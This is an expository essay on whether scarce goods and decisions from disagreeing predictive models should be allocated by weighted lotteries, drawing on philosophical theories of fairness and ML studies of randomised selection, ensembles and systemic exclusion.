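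Suppose the hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims. Leaving the kidney unused would be perfectly fair but a terrible waste. If the hospital uses it, only one patient can benefit, but the hospital can still treat them equally in one respect, by giving each the same chance of receiving it. On this view a lottery is always second best, because it is less fair than withholding the kidney but fairer than just giving it to one of them.

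Broome says that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and philosophers disagree about what he meant. One reading is that a chance is a substitute for the good itself. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager hold a view of this kind. They say that if P people are equally entitled to G units of a good, each should get a G/P chance of one unit, so each of the two patients should get a one-half chance of the kidney. The philosophers Peter Stone and Tim Henning object that a chance is no substitute, since the patient who loses the draw gets no part of the kidney.

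Piller argues that this objection misses Broome's point. On Piller's reading, a draw partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment but doesn't satisfy the loser's claim at all. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to predictive models and take the first reading, that a chance partly satisfies the claim itself. They call a chance "the next best thing to actually receiving the good." Piller's reading is easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that the chance was worth anything to the person who lost.

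Even where fairness calls for a draw, something else may matter more. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when one can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. He takes a similar view of choosing a soldier for a mission that will probably be fatal. All the soldiers have an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness calls for drawing lots, but it may be more important to send the one most likely to succeed.

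### Weighted draws for unequal claims

Claims are rarely exactly equal. Broome finds it implausible that fairness would give two people equal chances when their claims are equal, but give one of them no chance if that person's claim were slightly weaker. The smallest difference between claims would then outweigh all the fairness a lottery provides, and he thinks fairness matters more than that. He therefore suggests weighting the lottery, so that people with stronger claims have better chances but people with weaker ones still have some. Veldhuijzen notes that Dutch universities used to admit medical students this way, giving applicants with better school grades a higher chance. A law ended the practice in 2017, but lotteries were due to return from 2023.

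Hooker thinks weighted lotteries are badly wrong when one claim is much stronger than another. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger. About once in a thousand such cases, a lottery weighted 999 to 1 would save the finger and let the other person die. Hooker asks how it could be right to take any such risk. He also sees nothing unfair in favouring someone who is four times as deserving as someone else, instead of holding a draw with chances of 80% and 20%.

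Hooker has a simpler explanation of why equal claims call for equal chances. He says equal chances are the best substitute when equal outcomes are impossible or would require too great a sacrifice. This explanation applies to the two kidney patients without committing him to weighted lotteries.

Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in the medicine case. Every way of deciding is unfair in some respect, so one has to find the least unfair. Suppose two colleagues have finished a job early, but only one can go home. If their contributions justify chances of 51% and 49%, choosing the harder worker takes a 49% chance away from someone who did almost as much. A draw might send home the one who did slightly less, but that would hardly be unfair. If the contributions justify 90% and 10%, choosing the harder worker takes away only a 10% chance, while a draw might send home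 someone who did a ninth of the other's work. Piller thinks the draw is fairer in the first case and less fair in the second, and points out that Broome's own summary recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal."

Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, reads Broome more broadly, as holding that fairness requires a weighted lottery when people have competing claims to a single indivisible good. Hooker's example is a serious problem for that view, but not for Piller's version, which leaves room for disagreement mainly about near ties. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, opposes a draw in near ties. He argues that the fairness of a lottery counts only after fairness in the outcome, so it could never make up for even a slightly less fair result.

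### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone bases the fairness of lotteries on impartiality. An impartial decision-maker acts on the relevant reasons and no others. A stronger claim is a relevant reason to favour one person, and a lottery would ignore it. When the claims are equal, no relevant reason favours any of them, so anything else that influences the decision, such as a patient's charm or an official's mood, must be irrelevant. A lottery, which Stone defines as a process whose outcome nobody knows in advance, keeps such influences out.

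Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, is closer to Broome. He defends the lotteries for school places that caused a public outcry in Brighton and Hove, England. He argues that when families have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences, most obviously wealth. In his view, a lottery is fair because it gives each person an equal chance, which stands in for their equal claim.

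The process may not need to be truly random. According to Veldhuijzen, David Wasserman counts drafting men for the Vietnam War by birthday as a lottery, and would even count a rule that selects whoever has the largest pancreas. The best case for this view is that people need protection from favouritism, and any fact that nobody knows or can influence provides it.

A lender could use the same reasoning to argue that it has already held a lottery, because it trained its model from a random seed and nobody knew in advance which applicants would benefit. But Saunders thinks an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias, and there is reason to suspect bias here. The seed affects only some steps in training, so any bias in the records of past borrowers may affect every model the lender could have produced. The lender also keeps using the result of a single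 draw. If the army had used one draw of birthdays for every draft, it would always have taken people born on the same days.

### Close claims and uncertain claims

In Broome's examples, people know how strong the claims are. The loan applicant's scores of 0.54 and 0.44, however, reflect a disagreement about one person rather than a difference between two people's claims. Piller stresses that Broome doesn't recommend lotteries as a way of coping with ignorance. An expert who knew exactly how strong everyone's claims were would still hold a lottery.

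Jain and colleagues think that always picking the highest scores is unfair to low scorers who may well have strong claims, and that a draw would at least give them a chance. A decision-maker can only estimate how strong each person's claim is, using whatever facts it has recorded and whichever model it has trained, and some estimates are much less reliable than others. Someone with a strong claim may get a low score because the data contain only a few similar people, who all happened to have weak claims. A decision-maker that always picks the highest scores treats these estimates as exact, and the same people bear the errors every time.

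They also point out that in a census dataset used to predict income, 95% of people have recorded facts that occur among both high and low earners. This creates doubt about a person's income that would remain even if all the models agreed.

The obvious reply is that a decision-maker should act on its best estimate. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the first of two patients has the stronger claim. Choosing that patient would satisfy the stronger claim 60% of the time. A draw weighted 60 to 40 would do so with a probability of

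0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The draw makes the less fair outcome more likely, and if Lazenby is right, a fair procedure can't make up for that. People generally want a doctor to act on the most likely diagnosis rather than pick one at random, weighted by probability.

Jain and colleagues respond that a draw may not give up any real benefit, because the estimates are so uncertain. This is true in some cases. The lender's five models are equally accurate, so drawing one at random is as accurate, in expectation, as keeping any one of them. But uncertain scores can still be informative, and if the lender could combine the five into a better estimate, a draw would be less accurate than that estimate. The argument from uncertainty is therefore most convincing when the evidence is close to evenly balanced and the decision-maker has no good way to improve it.

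The best-estimate view has more trouble with systemic exclusion. If 20 employers choose between the same two candidates and all act on the same estimate that the first is 60% likely to have the stronger claim, the second gets no offers, despite a 40% chance of having the stronger claim. Draws would lead to more mistakes on average, but one person would be much less likely to bear all of them.

Whether conflicting scores affect the strength of a claim also depends on what it is a claim to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a prediction of survival may help to show how strong that claim is. If they simply have a claim to treatment, as Piller says one might think, the prediction doesn't affect it. Two patients in equal need then have equal claims, and fairness calls for a draw with equal chances, whatever the models predict. The benefit of longer predicted survival could still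 override fairness, but the more the models conflict about survival, the weaker that reason becomes.

Uncertainty also makes the weights hard to choose. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the weights in Broome's theory are almost impossible to calculate, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Jain and colleagues answer that any method of allocating resources faces the same difficulty. Piller suggests that one could pick a weight at random from the plausible range. Neither answer entirely removes the problem for the loan applicant. If three models out of five were favourable, the applicant would have a 60% chance of approval, which looks like a measure of the applicant's claim but partly reflects which five models the lender happened to train.

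### Scarce goods and individual judgements

Broome's argument for lotteries depends on scarcity, so it applies directly only where there isn't enough to go round, as with donor kidneys and job interviews. A lender with no fixed quota can approve everyone who qualifies, and a court can acquit every innocent defendant.

Jain and colleagues compare two kidney patients whose chances of survival are 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the first would save an average of 51 people per 100 kidneys, and a draw weighted by the chances of survival would save about 50. If the chances were 0.99 and 0.01, the figures would be 99 and about 98. The draw loses just under one life per 100 kidneys in either case, but it gives the weaker candidate a 49% chance of the kidney in the first and only a 1% chance in the second. That makes the draw much easier to justify in the first case, and Jain and colleagues accept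 that very strong and very weak claims may be better left out of it. The loss is larger for some intermediate differences, such as 12 or 13 lives per 100 kidneys when the chances are 0.75 and 0.25.

If equally good models conflicted about these patients, a difference of 0.02 would probably be too small to mean anything. The case for a nearly even draw would then be stronger, because the hospital would have little reason to think it was giving anything up by using one.

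Interviews are scarce too, but it is less clear that applicants have claims to them. Creel and Hellman deny that a private employer owes each applicant a non-arbitrary decision. But in the later paper with Jain and Wilson, Creel holds that once there is an opening, the best candidate may have a stronger claim than others. The two positions are compatible because a claim in Broome's sense is weaker than a right. Only the second, however, gives employers a fairness-based reason to hold a draw.

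Hooker observes that we hope the most deserving candidate gets the job, and don't expect employers to divide jobs in proportion to merit. That counts against a lottery for the job itself when the employer knows who is best. When choosing whom to interview, the employer doesn't know yet, and holds interviews to find out. A mistaken invitation wastes an hour or so. Jain and colleagues add that employers who always choose the same candidates may stop learning about anyone else. A draw among candidates whose model scores conflict is therefore easier to defend for interviews than for job offers.

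The loan applicant isn't competing with anyone, provided the lender has enough capital. The lender can treat two applicants with identical records equally by approving both or refusing both. If it draws a model separately for each application, it may approve one and refuse the other when it didn't have to. By Broome's standard, the draw would make the decision less fair. The applicant would have a three-in-five chance of approval, which is better than certain refusal under the model that gives 0.44 but worse than certain approval under the one that gives 0.54. The case for drawing is stronger if many lenders share a model, or if the lender can't afford to lend to everyone who qualifies.

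Jain and colleagues think randomising criminal verdicts would be unfair. A court has to determine whether the accusation against each defendant is true, and other defendants' claims have no bearing on that. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice. The teacher treats all the students the same and so meets Broome's comparative standard of fairness, but the students can still complain that nobody assessed their work. Hooker would also call this unfair. In his view, someone who owes money to two people and burns it all has treated them equally but not fairly. A defendant whose verdict depended on a draw would have the same complaint as the students, whether one calls it unfairness or injustice.

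In criminal law, if equally good assessments of the evidence conflict about whether someone is guilty, that doubt is a reason to acquit, and a draw would convict some defendants despite it. Sentencing courts don't apply the same standard of proof to a prediction of reoffending, but a judge faced with two conflicting risk tools, as in *State v. Gordon*, still has to assess the person rather than choose between the tools at random. However, courts do sometimes allocate scarce goods. If 30 eligible offenders are competing for ten places on a drug treatment programme, a draw among those with similar claims could be fair.

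## How can a random draw be run, and what does it cost?

A lender that wants to use chance could draw one of its five models and use it for everyone. It could also draw a model separately for each applicant. Or it could decide most applications in the usual way and hold a draw only for people whose scores conflict or are close to the threshold.

The loan applicant has a 60% chance of approval whether the lender draws one model for everybody or a new one for each person, because three of the five models would lead to approval. A single draw ensures that applicants with identical records get the same decision, whereas with separate draws, two people with this applicant's scores get different decisions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But if the model chosen in a single draw has an unnoticed fault, the fault affects every application, rather than the roughly one in five it would affect with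 separate draws.

In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues made an early proposal to draw a model at random from a deliberately varied set. They note that a single fixed model gives completely different outcomes to people just on either side of its boundary. A random draw makes the change more gradual because each model puts the boundary in a different place.

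If the models are only roughly equal in accuracy, the expected error of either method is the average of the models' errors. So if each model errs on at most one percentage point more people than the best model, the lender's expected error rate is at most one point higher than it would be with the best model.

If a lender draws only in disputed cases and gives each disputed applicant a chance equal to the share of favourable models, the effect on that person is the same as drawing a model afresh. Applicants on whom all five models agree are also unaffected by the choice of method, since any model drawn would give the same decision. The methods differ when the number of places is fixed, or when the lender uses a single model to identify borderline cases. This applicant would probably look borderline to a lender whose model gave 0.54 or 0.44, but not to one whose model gave 0.27.

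Suppose the applicant goes to three lenders that all have the same five models. If the lenders share one draw, the applicant has a 40% chance of being refused by all three. If each lender draws for itself, that chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The expected number of approvals per applicant is 1.8 in both cases, but with separate draws about 94 of 100 applicants with these scores could borrow from at least one lender, compared with 60 on average with a shared draw.

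Independent draws help less when few models favour a person. In the pymetrics simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, the least-recommended applicant had recommendations from 52 of 495 models, or about 11%. Someone with that chance in each of ten independent draws would have roughly a one-in-three chance of losing all ten. This is only an illustration, because the models were built for different positions and an employer couldn't substitute one for another.

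### Drawing for a fixed number of places

When there are fewer places than people with a claim to one, the decision-maker can't simply draw a separate model for each person, because too many or too few people might succeed. Jain and colleagues, who base their case for lotteries on Broome's theory of claims, fill the places one at a time. In each round of what they call an iterative weighted selection, every remaining person has a chance of

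chance in this round = person's claim ÷ total claims of everyone not yet chosen

Suppose three people with claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compete for two places. Their chances in the first round are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the person with the strongest claim wins, the other two have chances of 60% and 40% in the second round. Over both rounds, their chances of getting a place are about 84%, 68% and 49%. People with stronger claims have better chances, but not in proportion to their claims, because nobody can win twice. The strongest claim is 2.5 times the weakest, but the chance is only about 1.7 times as high.

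In a full lottery of this kind, people with very weak claims sometimes get places ahead of people with very strong ones. Jain and colleagues therefore also describe a partial lottery, in which the people with the strongest claims get places automatically and people near the cut-off enter a draw for the rest. With 1,000 people and 250 places, for example, the top 125 might get places automatically. The next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the other 125 places, and the remaining 625 people would get nothing.

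Both procedures take the strength of each claim as given. When a model has to estimate it, Jain and colleagues suggest using disagreement between retrained models to decide who enters the draw:

1. Train several models, each on a different random sample of the training data.
2. Record which people each model places in the top group, where the size of the group is the number of places.
3. Give a place to everyone whom all the models put in the top group.
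4. Exclude everyone whom none of the models put there.
5. Draw for the remaining places among the rest, weighting each person by the share of models that put them in the top group.

This procedure and the partial lottery can give different people a chance of selection. Someone just below one model's cut-off has no chance under this procedure if every retrained model also puts them just below it, while someone far below that cut-off may have a chance because several other models rank them near the top. Jain and colleagues describe weighting the draw by the share of models, but their published pseudocode weights it by the estimated claims, so the intended weights are slightly uncertain.

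### The cost in accuracy

Jain and colleagues tested the procedures on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, using 78,294 people who had received no assistance such as job-search help or training. They imagined a programme to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, and measured utility as the share of selected people who did stay unemployed that long. Choosing at random from everybody would have given a utility of 44%.

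For the version based on disagreement, they trained 11 models, each on half of the available training data, and selected a quarter of the people. The table compares the results with those from always taking the highest scores and from a partial lottery near the cut-off that randomised the same number of places among the same number of people. A random forest combines many decision trees.

| Type of model | Places randomised | People in the draw | Utility without a draw | Utility, draw based on disagreement | Utility, draw near the cut-off |
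|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With random forests, a draw decided almost a third of the places for a loss of 0.2 percentage points. Out of 1,000 places, about two more would have gone to someone who found work within a year. The loss was small partly because the predictions were weak. Even the best selection was wrong about more than a third of the people in it, so exchanging some of them for others with similar prospects made little difference.

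The draw based on disagreement sometimes reduced utility more than a draw near the cut-off. When the programme used decision trees to select only 10% of people, the models agreed so rarely that the draw based on disagreement filled 97% of places. Utility fell by 4.9 points, compared with 1.2 for a draw near the cut-off. Selecting 10% may be more realistic than selecting a larger share, since the most effective Swiss programmes had room for fewer than 5% of people.

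Jain and colleagues also tried a draw among people whose records were unlike the training data. Everyone in this group had an equal chance at the places that its top scorers would have received. With random forests, this randomised only 1% of places but still lost 0.4 points. The loss is large for so few places because an equal draw ignores the information in the group's scores.

### How many people still miss out everywhere

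The main benefit Jain and colleagues claim for draws is a lower systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses. They simulated 1,000 people and several decision-makers whose estimates of each person's claim differed by small random errors. In one setting, each decision-maker selected a quarter of the people, giving half its places to those with the strongest claims and filling the rest by a draw among people near the cut-off. With more than two decision-makers, the exclusion rate fell by over 20%, while expected utility fell by about 2%. In the Swiss data too, utility fell slightly and exclusion fell much more. When the models were decision trees, the draw based on disagreement gave the best trade-off between utility and exclusion, but the ranking of the methods changed with the type of model and the number of places.

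The number of interviews available limits how many applicants a random draw can help. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all choose the same people, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each chooses entirely at random, 42% get none (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Even if the employers coordinated so that nobody got two interviews, 25% would get none.

The promised reduction also depends on three assumptions. There must be many more people with similarly strong claims than there are places. The decision-makers must already be excluding largely the same people, because draws add little if their choices differ a good deal. Each decision-maker must also draw independently. If a vendor ran one lottery and sold the result to all its clients, it would change who was excluded but not how many.

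The benefit of randomising also depends on what is being allocated. Spreading interviews over more people reduces exclusion. But someone who is offered two donor kidneys or two full-time jobs can usually take only one, so the other goes to somebody else even without randomising. For such goods, the fall in the measured exclusion rate overstates the benefit, much as Hedden and Raghavan argue about jobs.

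Jain and colleagues see a similar benefit over time. Someone who gets a first job has a stronger case for a second, so always choosing the top candidate can turn a small initial advantage into a large one. In their model, draws at each stage reduce the share of people who never get anything, if an early success improves later chances enough.

### Do equally good models choose different people?

Drawing a model at random spreads opportunities only if the models would select different people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested this with a partly synthetic dataset modelled on the patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital's care programme for high-risk patients had too few places for everyone who might benefit. A patient counted as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers repeatedly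 took 1,000 patients and compared which of them different good models would select.

They produced the models in four ways: using different features, resampling the training data, shuffling the order of the data during training, and slightly altering a finished network's weights. Each method gave roughly 1,000 models or more in most settings, but many of them selected exactly the same patients. In one setting, 999 models with altered weights selected only 54 different sets of patients. In that setting, 32% of patients were qualified and there were places for 25%. The table shows what happened to the qualified patients.

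| How the models differed | Rejected by every model | Selected by some models | Selected by every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10.3% | 79.7% | 10.1% |
| Training sample | 16.3% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Order of the data | 28.5% | 5.4% | 66.1% |
| Altered weights | 26.5% | 8.3% | 65.1% |

Any single model had to leave out just under a third of qualified patients, because there weren't enough places and some went to patients who weren't qualified. Drawing among models with altered weights would have helped very few people. Drawing among models with different features would have helped many more, but a patient may have been selected by only one of more than a thousand models. On average, two of those models gave 95% of patients the same outcome.

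Jain, Wang and colleagues compare this with all possible selections with the same number of qualified patients. Suppose six of ten people are qualified, and a model selects four of them and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six and four ways to choose one of the other four, which makes 60 equally good selections. In the hospital setting, two selections drawn from all the equally good ones would give a patient the same outcome only 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that sets of good models miss most of the possible variety.

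The comparison is demanding because nobody can list the 60 selections without knowing who is qualified, which the hospital would learn only a year later. It shows that the hospital could have reached the same success rate without always rejecting the same qualified patients, but not how to identify those patients in advance.

Every good model gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick white patients, so some exclusion would remain whichever of these models was chosen. Averaging the models didn't restore the missing variety either, and the patients it selected were older than those in a typical equally good selection.

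A draw near a single model's cut-off often did about as well as switching between models. In one version, the hospital gave three quarters of the places to the highest scorers and filled the rest by a draw among the next-highest scorers, with two patients in the draw for each place. In the setting shown in the table, 86.9% of the selected patients were qualified, compared with an average of 87.6% for the good models. Drawing for half of the places lowered the share to 83.4%.

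The loss from a random draw depended heavily on how scarce places were. When 55% of patients were qualified and the hospital had room for only 10%, filling half of the places by draw caused no measurable loss, because the patients just below the cut-off were almost certain to be qualified as well. When the hospital had room for 50%, the same kind of draw led to a loss of 5.4 points. The loss is therefore smallest when many qualified people compete for few places, which is also when a draw is easiest to justify.

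### Setting the chances

The share of retrained models that place someone in the top group is a rough estimate of the probability that the person belongs there. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) base their definition of fairness on that probability. If a person is truly among the best *k* with probability ρ, the ranking should place them in the top *k* with probability at least φρ, where φ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strict the rule is. When φ is 1, software draws one possible merit value for each person from the estimated distribution and ranks people by those values.

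In a test on film ratings, full fairness to the films lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under extreme settings. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the industry would consider 2% substantial. Their theoretical example shows that the loss in quality can be far greater. Suppose a job portal knows of one candidate with a merit of 1. It also knows that one of 100 other candidates is very slightly better and the rest are useless, but it doesn't know which one is better. The known candidate is never the best, so the rule at full strength gives that person no chance and each of the others a 1% chance. The expected merit of the person chosen falls from 1 to about 0.01. Singh and colleagues see this as an incentive for the portal to learn more about the 100 candidates, but until it does, it passes over a very good candidate for someone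 who is probably useless.

Research funders have used lotteries more than most organisations. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013, the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019, and the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation now run them too. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the two main designs. Most funders reject proposals below a threshold and draw with equal chances among the rest, so a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. The Swiss foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line and draws among those whose range includes the line.

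Such a lottery may decide very few cases. When Goldberg and colleagues reconstructed the Swiss selection for 353 proposals from 2020, 28% got funding outright and 3.7% entered the draw, where each had a 54% chance of being funded.

They also prove that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews never needs a draw to maximise expected quality. A draw's expected quality is an average over the possible choices, so it can't be higher than that of the best choice. A draw can, however, protect against the worst case when the funder doesn't trust any probability model. If two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant, whichever the funder chooses might be the worse one, but a coin toss guarantees a 50% chance of choosing the better one. Goldberg and colleagues extend this reasoning to many proposals with MERIT, a method that sets each proposal's chance of funding to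 give the best result under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow.

The ranges could come from conflicting models. If the lender had only a limited number of loans, it could represent the applicant by the range from 0.27 to 0.62, which would overlap with many other applicants' ranges. MERIT uses only the order of the ranges, so it would make no difference that three of the five scores are above 0.50. Leaving this out is a reasonable precaution if the scores mean little, but it discards useful information if the models are well calibrated.

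Under both the Swiss method and MERIT, adding a grant can lower a proposal's chance of funding, which a losing applicant would find hard to accept. With one grant, two leading proposals might each have a 50% chance. With two grants, the stronger might be certain to get one, while the other competes with two more proposals for the second and its chance falls to a third. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%.

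Small changes in reviews can matter just as much. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could move a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs. They propose a rule in which chances rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant, but never below 0 or above 1

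The funder chooses the slope, and the constant is then set so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In their example of four proposals and two grants, the slope is 2 and the constant is −0.6. A score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and 0.7 gives 80%. A score of 0.3 or less gives no chance, and 0.8 or more guarantees a grant.

The slope also determines how much quality the funder might give up. Rearranged, their result for scores between 0 and 1 is

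greatest expected loss per place = (1 − share selected) ÷ (4 × slope)

If the funder selects a quarter of the proposals, the expected loss per place is at most 0.094 with a slope of 2 and at most 0.019 with a slope of 10. The steeper rule is more accurate but more sensitive to small changes in a score. A lender that applied such a rule to one model's scores would remove the sharp jump at 0.50, but the applicant's chance of a loan would still depend on which model the lender used.

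### Recording a draw and explaining the result

A draw is easy to record. The Swiss foundation publicly draws papers from a glass jar. Goldberg and colleagues recommend systematic sampling, which needs only one random number however many people are involved. The organiser divides a line into one section per person, each as long as that person's chance of being selected, so the line's total length equals the number of places. The organiser then picks a random point between 0 and 1 and selects the people whose sections contain that point or any point a whole number of units further along.

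With the four proposals above, the proposal with a 20% chance covers the line from 0 to 0.2, the one with an 80% chance covers 0.2 to 1, and the certain one covers 1 to 2. If the random number is 0.5, the draw selects the proposals at 0.5 and 1.5, which are the 80% proposal and the certain one. Anyone who has the list of chances and the random number can check the result. But the organiser has to fix the list, including its order, before drawing the number. Otherwise it could reorder the list to suit a favoured candidate or discard draws until it got the result it wanted.

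Without such a record, an outsider can't tell from one outcome whether any draw took place. Singh and colleagues point out that repeated decisions are easier to check. If a lender decides 1,000 applications that each have a 60% chance of approval, it should approve between about 570 and 630 about 95% of the time. But a total in that range wouldn't show that the lender left each result to chance, since it could have picked the 600 people it liked best. When a single draw picks one model for everybody, an auditor has no frequencies to examine, so a public record matters most in that case.

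Singh and colleagues add that the results for equally good candidates even out over many draws, which may be why chance seems more acceptable for ranking products in an online shop than for filling one job.

A loan applicant who loses the draw can still get a fairly full explanation. The lender could say that three of its five models favoured approval, that this gave the applicant a 60% chance, and that it drew one of the other two. It could also give the main reasons for the drawn model's score and explain how to improve the chance of approval. Raising one of the two unfavourable scores to 0.50 would increase the chance to 80%, and raising both would increase it to 100%, provided the other three models still favoured approval.

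The lender can't explain why this applicant lost and another with the same chance won. An employer that chooses a graduate with an average grade of 3.91 over one with 3.90 can point to a rule, but Singh and colleagues regard that choice as essentially random too. They suspect that many organisations care more about being able to defend a decision than about making a fair one. Some methods are also easier to understand than others. Goldberg and colleagues consider the rule with steadily rising chances easy to explain, but concede that MERIT may be harder to interpret than a lottery with a single threshold.

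Disclosure needn't make the system easy to manipulate. An applicant who knows the lender's only model can focus on raising that model's score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues observe that an applicant facing a random draw has to know all the models and their chances of being drawn, and score well enough to pass most of them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) likewise argues that a lender can publish the full mixture of models and still discourage manipulation. The paper acknowledges that a draw may treat people in the same position differently and will reject some who deserve approval.

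### Applying again until the draw succeeds

Making a new random draw for every application gives people a reason to keep applying. The loan applicant would have an 84% chance of at least one approval in two attempts and a 99% chance in five. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes the same problem for a bank that approves everyone above an upper threshold, refuses everyone below a lower one and tosses a coin for those in between. If clients can have the model rerun until it approves them, everyone above the lower threshold eventually gets a loan. The coin toss then no longer affects who gets a loan, and any fairness between groups that depended on it is lost.

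Drawing one model for everybody avoids this, because a second application with the same facts gets the same answer until the lender draws again. A lender that prefers separate draws can keep each applicant's random number on file and reuse it. It would have to reuse the number even if the application changed slightly, because otherwise people could get a new draw by adjusting their stated income by a few dollars. A real improvement would still count, because it would change the models' scores and therefore the chance of approval that the stored number is compared with.

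*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies procedures that sample a single fixed yes-or-no rule from a randomised one while preserving its useful properties, including similar treatment of similar people. Each person then gets the same answer every time the rule is applied.

Storing the result also keeps the lender from repeating a draw until it can refuse someone it doesn't want. The applicant can still go to a different lender with its own draw, which is how the chance of refusal everywhere falls from 40% to 6.4% with three lenders. One attempt at each of several lenders achieves the purpose of a draw, but repeated attempts at one lender defeat it, even though they lower the chance of refusal in the same way.

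## What is gained and lost by averaging the scores?

A lender that doesn't want to leave decisions to chance can combine its models into one predictor, called an ensemble. People with identical records then always get the same decision, and nobody can improve their chances just by applying again. But the lender has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that choice determines the loan applicant's outcome.

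The mean of the five scores is 2.45 ÷ 5 = 0.49, so a lender that used the mean would refuse the loan. The lender would approve it if it used the median (the middle score), which is 0.54, or a majority vote, which would be three to two in favour. With an odd number of models and a single threshold, the median and the vote always give the same decision, because the middle score reaches the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores do.

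The mean gives a different answer because it depends on how low the lowest score is. If that score were 0.32 instead of 0.27, the mean would be 0.50 and the lender would approve. The median would stay at 0.54 even if the lowest score were 0.01. Which rule is better depends on why one model's score is so low. The median discards useful information if that model uses a relevant fact that the other four leave out, but it protects the applicant from a fluke if the score reflects a few unusual past borrowers.

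Overall accuracy probably won't show which rule to prefer. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) found no major differences in their results between voting and averaging the scores. That is unsurprising, since the two rules can give different decisions only for people whose scores fall on both sides of the threshold. For those people, the choice of rule can be as arbitrary as the choice of model. Dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest, another common rule, gives the applicant 0.52. A lender that picked its rule after seeing the scores could justify either decision, so it should fix the rule in advance and apply it to everyone.

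### Why averages are steadier

Suppose the lender could start again with a different sample of past borrowers and train *k* new models on it. The applicant's scores would change. If each model's score has variance *s*² from one sample to the next, and any two models' scores have correlation *r*, then

variance of the mean = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

The formula comes from adding the *k* variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances between different models, where each covariance is *rs*², and dividing by *k*². If the scores are unrelated, averaging five models reduces the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging five models reduces it to 60% and averaging 100 reduces it to 50.5%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%.

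The remaining part, *rs*², is error that the models share because they learned from the same borrowers. To reduce it, the lender needs more data, or models that differ more from each other. The formula doesn't include error that would recur with every sample, such as a bias in compiling the records, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

The spread of the applicant's scores reflects only the error that averaging can remove. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, and averaging five of them reduces the random variation to about 0.06 (0.14 ÷ √5), so another five models trained on the same data could easily have produced a mean above 0.50. If the mean score across all the models the lender might train is 0.49, the lender would need nearly 800 models before the 0.01 gap between that mean and the threshold equalled two standard errors. Even then, the applicant's true chance of repaying could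 be well above or below 0.49, because averaging doesn't remove error that the models share.

Averaging also tends to improve accuracy. For squared error, a standard measure of how far scores lie from outcomes, the gain is exact:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of their scores from the mean

For the applicant, the last term is about 0.016. If the applicant repays, the models' average squared error is 0.276 and the mean's is 0.260. If the applicant defaults, the figures are 0.256 and 0.240. The mean's squared error is never higher than the models' average, and the gap grows as the models disagree more. This guarantee doesn't extend to individual yes-or-no decisions. If the applicant would have repaid, a lender that used the mean would wrongly reject someone whom three of its five models would have approved.

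### Averaging and fairness between groups

Averaging can be particularly useful after a developer adjusts models to treat groups more evenly, because such adjustments can make the models conflict more. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained models that differed only in their random seed to predict students' performance. The models mostly agreed until the researchers applied a standard method for reducing the gap in error rates between racial groups. Predictions then stayed consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin toss.

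A fairness requirement can increase conflict between models even though it rules some of them out. In a simple example from Long and colleagues, one threshold gives the fewest errors when there is no such requirement. The requirement excludes that threshold and leaves two equally good ones, one on either side of it. Everyone who falls between those two then gets a prediction that depends on which one the developer picks.

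In data from Brazilian college entrance exams, the adjustments reduced the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. However, two of the methods made scores much less consistent for half of the people, which these figures do not show. (Models produced by another method agreed on 90% of people.) Averaging removed the added inconsistency. Ensembles of 30 adjusted models varied no more than the original unadjusted models, and 17 were enough in the other student dataset. The ensembles also kept the smaller gap in error rates, although Long and colleagues have no proof that they always will.

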